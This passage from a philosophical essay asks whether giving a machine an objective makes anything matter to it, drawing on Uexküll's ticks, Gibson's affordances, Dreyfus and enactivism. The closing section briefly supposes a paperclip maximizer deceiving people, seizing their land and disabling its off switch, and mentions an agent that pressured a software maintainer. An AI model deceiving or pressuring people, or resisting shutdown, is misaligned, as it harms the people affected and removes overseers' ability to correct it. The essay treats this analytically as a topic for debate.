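Some of what people call meaning needs no standard. A tree's rings correlate with years, and their widths follow the order of wet and dry seasons, so the trunk has information about the past and a structure that matches it. Natural latents are similar, since they depend on how the observations relate to each other and not on what anyone wants from them.

Structure alone doesn't determine what a signal means, though, because the same structure can match more than one thing. The angle and length of a honeybee's dance match the direction and distance of nectar, but they match a spot equally far away in the opposite direction just as well. The dance is about the nectar because other bees use it to find food, and they would go hungry if they flew the other way.

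Trees sometimes grow two rings in one year, when a summer drought interrupts their growth. Foresters call the extra one a false ring. It is as reliable a trace of the drought as the other rings are of winters, and it is false only for someone counting rings to find the tree's age. Every existing account of error seems to need some standard of this sort for what a signal should indicate, although the standard can come from selection, learning, survival or somebody's use of the signal.

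The tracker's engineers set the standard for whether its reports are correct, so its report that a laundry trolley was a person stays false whatever the machine is now scored on. But the report's content then depends on the engineers' intentions, and a full theory would also have to explain how those intentions came to be about people.

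## Does giving a machine an objective make anything matter to it?

The tracker's report about the laundry trolley was false, but the mistake made no difference to the tracker, whereas an animal that misreads its surroundings may starve. Some biologists and philosophers think that things can matter only to a creature with something to lose, and that an objective doesn't give a machine anything to lose.

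### The world of a tick

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934), in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, used the word *Umwelt* for the part of an animal's surroundings that it perceives and acts on. His best-known example is a female tick. She has no eyes, but her skin is sensitive to light, which guides her to the tip of a twig. She hangs there until she smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin glands of all mammals, and then lets go. Landing on hair makes her run about until she reaches warm, bare skin, where she bores in.

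*A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, an earlier translation of the same book, describes experiments in which ticks bored through artificial membranes and drank any liquid behind them that was at the right temperature. So a mammal appears in the tick's environment only as a smell, a bump and some warmth. Uexküll thought having few signals was useful because it lets a creature act with certainty.

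The tick is weaker evidence for the registration thesis than she appears to be. She seems to take in only what her life depends on, but her sense organs make that selection, and Uexküll didn't think that an animal's own goals explained how it was built. In his example, a hen runs to help a chick she can hear peeping, even if she can't see it, but ignores a chick struggling in plain view under a glass jar that blocks the sound. An agent whose objective was to protect the chick would have reason to respond in both cases. Uexküll concluded that the hen has no such goal and is following what he called Nature's plan.

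Uexküll thought an animal's present state could change what a thing means to it. If a hermit crab has lost the anemones that protect its shell from squid, it puts a new anemone on the shell. If it has lost the shell as well, it tries to crawl into the anemone. If it is hungry, it starts to eat the anemone. Uexküll wrote that the same anemone has a protective "tone" in the first case, a dwelling tone in the second and a feeding tone in the third.

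Looking for one thing can also keep a person from noticing another. Uexküll once failed to see a glass carafe on the table in front of him because he was looking for the clay pitcher that usually stood there. This is only an anecdote, and it shows at most that he didn't notice the carafe, though his eyes may well have registered it.

### What a postbox offers

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), the psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. Because a child's knees are lower than an adult's, a surface can afford sitting to one and not the other. Likewise, a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one.

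Affordances therefore depend on the animal's body and abilities, but Gibson denied that they depend on what it currently wants. The psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to send. Gibson replied that for anyone who writes letters in a place with a postal service, the postbox always affords posting them. Needing to send a letter may make a person notice the postbox, but it doesn't change what the postbox affords.

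Uexküll would therefore say that the anemone's meaning changes with the crab's mood, while Gibson would say that the anemone offers protection and food all along, and hunger affects only which of these the crab notices. For Gibson, the anemone never offers a place to live, since the crab can't get in. He would presumably call the crab's attempt to get in a misperception, like walking into a closed glass door.

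In Gibson's sense, the nurse offers the delivery machine a way through the ward door even when it has no reason to go through and she is not a resource to it. Listing what the machine could do with her help requires knowing its abilities and surroundings, and working out which of those things it has reason to do also requires knowing its objective.

Gibson's account still relies on standards. He divides affordances into benefits and injuries, and ties both to biological facts, such as whether a plant feeds an animal or poisons it. That works for animals because they can sicken and die. It is much less clear what would count as a benefit to a delivery machine, apart from whatever its designers chose to score.

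### Relevance and caring

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades criticising attempts to build intelligent machines out of facts and rules. A review of his work in The New York Review of Books lists human abilities that he thought no computer could reproduce, including a dim awareness that some vague factor is relevant and the ability to ignore meanings of a word that don't fit the context. Language models now do the second routinely, so that part of his prediction has failed.

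Dreyfus's objection also concerned where relevance comes from. If engineers give the delivery machine a long list of facts about the hospital, it still needs a way to select the ones that bear on the present situation. If they add rules for that, it needs a way to select the rules that apply. A nurse who hears a cry from a patient's room doesn't seem to go through any such list. Dreyfus, following the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, thought that people find things already useful, urgent or in the way. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* quotes him as saying that the meaningful objects we live among "are not a model of the world stored in our mind or brain".

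Some researchers tried to build machines on Heidegger's ideas. Dreyfus (2007) argued in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* that fixing their work would require making it more Heideggerian. According to *Hubert Dreyfus*, an encyclopedia article, he held that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body and a social upbringing more or less like ours. That may explain why a machine without them wouldn't share our sense of what matters, but it doesn't show that nothing could matter to the machine, since things can matter to a tick, which has neither a human body nor a human upbringing.

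Another philosopher, John Haugeland, put the objection in terms of caring, writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that understanding what people say often requires a grasp of what is at stake for them, which a system with nothing at stake would lack. This is doubtful as a claim about what machines can do, since a paperclip maximizer could understand people well enough to deceive them without caring about them. Haugeland's point is stronger as a claim about the machine's own situation, because predicting what matters to people, however well, doesn't settle whether anything matters to the machine.

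### Staying alive by one's own activity

Enactivists explain minds through the activity of living bodies. Some of them think all significance comes from precariousness, the condition of having to keep rebuilding oneself to stay alive. A living cell, for example, dies if it stops replacing its parts. Among these parts are enzymes, which drive the chemical reactions that the cell uses to make more enzymes. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) uses this example and gives the most basic standard as "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive".

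The previous section described a measure of meaning based on how well a system persists, which can also be applied to a rock or a hurricane. The enactivist condition is stricter because the system has to produce the parts and processes that keep it going. A candle flame doesn't meet this condition because, although it sustains itself for a while, it doesn't produce its own wick.

The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-maintenance isn't enough either. It separates being alive from being dead, but it doesn't make one living state better than another. For things to matter in degrees, a system must also detect when it is drifting towards failure and act to prevent it. A simple example would be a bacterium that swims towards sugar when its supply runs low.

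*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) uses three conditions for agency from Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must maintain itself as a distinct individual, act by norms of its own, and be a source of its interactions with its surroundings instead of only undergoing them. The bacterium meets all three. The delivery machine arguably meets the last, since it drives itself down the corridor, but engineers built its body and wrote its norms. Needing battery power doesn't change this, because a machine with a dead battery stays intact until somebody plugs it in, whereas a cell that runs out of energy decays.

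The best argument for this view is probably what happens when a goal changes. Suppose engineers reverse the sign of the machine's score overnight, so that it loses 100 points for each delivery. The next day it will avoid deliveries and do well by its new objective, and nothing else about the machine makes avoiding them a mistake. By contrast, a mutant bacterium that swims away from food will starve, no matter how reliably it swims away. It has something to lose however anyone describes its goal. On this view, an assigned objective gives the machine a score but doesn't make any score good or bad for it.

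### Small worlds and large ones

Jaeger and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms work out what is relevant. They say that algorithms operate in "small worlds", such as chess, in which someone has already defined the possible situations and actions. Organisms live in a "large world", where cues are ambiguous and no one has a complete list of the features that might matter.

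What matters in a large world depends on the creature as well as its surroundings. A porpoise and a single-celled paramecium both swim in water. Water is like thick syrup to something as small as a paramecium, which has to drill its way through. This thickness hardly affects the porpoise, which has to deal instead with the flow of water around its body. Both may be looking for food, so a difference in aims doesn't explain why different properties of water matter to them.

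The central argument is a regress. Suppose the delivery machine has to decide which features of the hospital to consider. It could treat this as an optimisation problem and search for the set of features that leads to the best score, but it would need a list of candidates to search. A wet floor belongs on the list, and perhaps the time of day, but it is unclear whether the song on a radio does. Choosing the list is another optimisation problem, which needs a list of its own, and so on. Rules of thumb don't stop the regress. "Ignore whatever isn't moving" works in some situations, but the machine must first recognise that it is in one of them.

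This shows that no agent can choose all its distinctions by calculating beforehand. But an agent can start with distinctions it never chose, so the argument leaves open whether organisms do something no algorithm could. The tick, for example, responds to butyric acid presumably because ancestors that responded to useless smells left fewer offspring. Training can shape a neural network in a broadly similar way.

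Jaeger and colleagues reply that training still confines a machine to a framework that a programmer supplied, even if only indirectly. That seems true, but the framework can be very broad. Language models trained to predict human text learned to make distinctions that no programmer listed.

Jaeger and colleagues also argue that an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities it encounters keep reshaping one another, so no one can fully specify any of them in advance. Mutual dependence alone doesn't put something beyond computation. Economists' programs, for example, routinely solve for prices and demand even though each depends on the other. Jaeger and colleagues accept that programs can imitate parts of the process, and claim only that something will always be left over. Their argument leaves open whether that remainder would stop a machine from doing any particular task.

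Other researchers are using part of the same theory in software. *Realize What Matters* (2026) takes an account of relevance by John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, and turns it into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. It too argues that goals alone don't determine what is relevant, because what an agent learns from acting changes what it attends to next.

### Is control enough?

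On the rival view, having a goal consists only in controlling something. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set value and acts to reduce the difference, and it acts again if someone opens a window. Someone who holds this view can say that the open window matters to the thermostat in a very thin sense, and that a blocked door would matter to the delivery machine in a richer sense because the machine can respond to it in more ways.

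Uexküll imagined an argument between a physiologist who sees the tick as a machine and a biologist who doesn't. The physiologist finds sense organs, nerves and muscles, but no sign of an operator. The biologist answers that living tissue differs from machinery, because a muscle contracts in response to a nerve, an acid or an electric current, while a bell rings only if its clapper swings in a certain way. This reply is weak because a machine can also respond in the same way to different causes, as a smoke alarm does to smoke, steam and a finger on the test button.

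The control view's own problem is that it sets a very low standard for mattering. Few people would feel they had wronged a thermostat by opening a window. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) therefore propose a stricter standard in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*. In their view, an event has meaning for a system only if the system recognises how the event affects its own goals. The system must also recognise its limits, because an agent that always achieved its goals would have no reason to be concerned about anything.

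They describe a program that starts with no knowledge of its goals or abilities and learns about them from a record of its actions and their results. It works out what it seems to be trying to achieve, what each action requires, and what has to happen first. If the delivery machine did the same with its own log, it might conclude that it behaves as if it wanted boxes to reach patients, that it can't open the ward door, and that the nurse contributed to yesterday's delivery by opening it.

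A machine that attributes goals to itself would have knowledge about itself that a thermostat lacks. But learning what its goal is differs from having a goal of its own. A person could learn from her diary that she always takes the same route home and still not care about the route. Botelho and colleagues allow that the goals a system attributes to itself may not be what drives it. They call the result "cold" meaning, as opposed to meaning that the system feels, which they don't claim to have produced.

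The three standards disagree even about simple cases:

| What it takes for something to matter to a system | Delivery machine | The same machine after studying its log | Tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts to reach some result and tries again if it fails | yes | yes | yes |
| It recognises its own goals and limits | no | yes | probably not |
| It keeps itself in existence by its own activity | no | no | yes |

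The tick passes the first test because she climbs back up if she lands on something cold. She probably fails the second, which seems to require more thought than a tick can manage.

### Did evolution assign our goals?

Botelho and colleagues also object that living things are in the same position as programs, since a bacterium does whatever its chemistry and surroundings make it do. If meaning could arise from such beginnings through evolution, they see no reason it couldn't arise in software. One could add that people didn't choose to want food, company or sleep. We got these goals from evolution, much as a machine gets its objective from engineers.

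An enactivist can answer that evolution isn't a designer and has no purposes to impose. But if lightning made an exact copy of the delivery machine, as it copies a man in the Swampman thought experiment, nobody would have assigned the copy its objective. Yet it would be odd if deliveries mattered to the copy and not to the original. So whether a goal makes anything matter to a machine doesn't seem to depend on where the goal came from.

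That leaves precariousness, which is a fact about how a system works now. Jaeger and colleagues say that nothing outside the living world has the organisation that precariousness requires. If engineers built a machine that made and repaired its own parts, and fell apart when it stopped doing so, they would have given it something to lose. Its stake would be real as well as assigned, so the enactivist could no longer object merely that somebody had built it in.

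Survival can't explain everything that matters to people, though. A nurse may care about a patient she will never see again, and some people risk their lives for strangers. *Transforming Agency* describes a broader kind of enactivism in which our goals go beyond biological needs, and a person is partly "a mesh of habits" that maintains its own identity. This view better explains why the nurse cares, but it also makes machines harder to exclude, because an enactivist who accepts it would have to explain why a machine couldn't acquire habits and come to depend on them.

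### What this changes for the paperclip maximizer

The paperclip argument doesn't assume that anything matters to the agent. The agent only has to predict which plan will produce the most paperclips and carry it out. If that plan involves taking people's land, they lose the land whether the agent wants paperclips as a person wants things or only computes a number.

Whether anything matters to a machine could affect how dangerous it is, if a machine can't be very capable unless something matters to it. If algorithms couldn't determine what is relevant, a paperclip maximizer might overlook something important as soon as it left its small world. But the agent that pressured a software maintainer had only a security puzzle to solve, and it still worked out whose approval it needed.

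The dispute matters more for the claim that a paperclip maximizer would find people meaningless. If significance requires a stake of one's own, and the maximizer has none, then paperclips are as meaningless to it as people are. If control is enough for significance, people mean something to the maximizer as long as they can help or hinder it.

Uexküll thought that an animal distinguishes only as many objects as it has actions to perform on them. A paramecium has so few actions that everything it met would have the same "obstacle tone", if it could represent objects at all. A paperclip maximizer that could bargain, lie, hire and build would have many more actions, so on Uexküll's view it would distinguish many kinds of people and things.

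Having something at stake would not make a maximizer care about people either. A tick has its survival at stake, but to the tick a person is only a smell, a bump and a warm place to drink. A maximizer that had to keep rebuilding itself to survive would still have the same reasons to use people or remove them, and its survival might give it another reason to disable its off switch.
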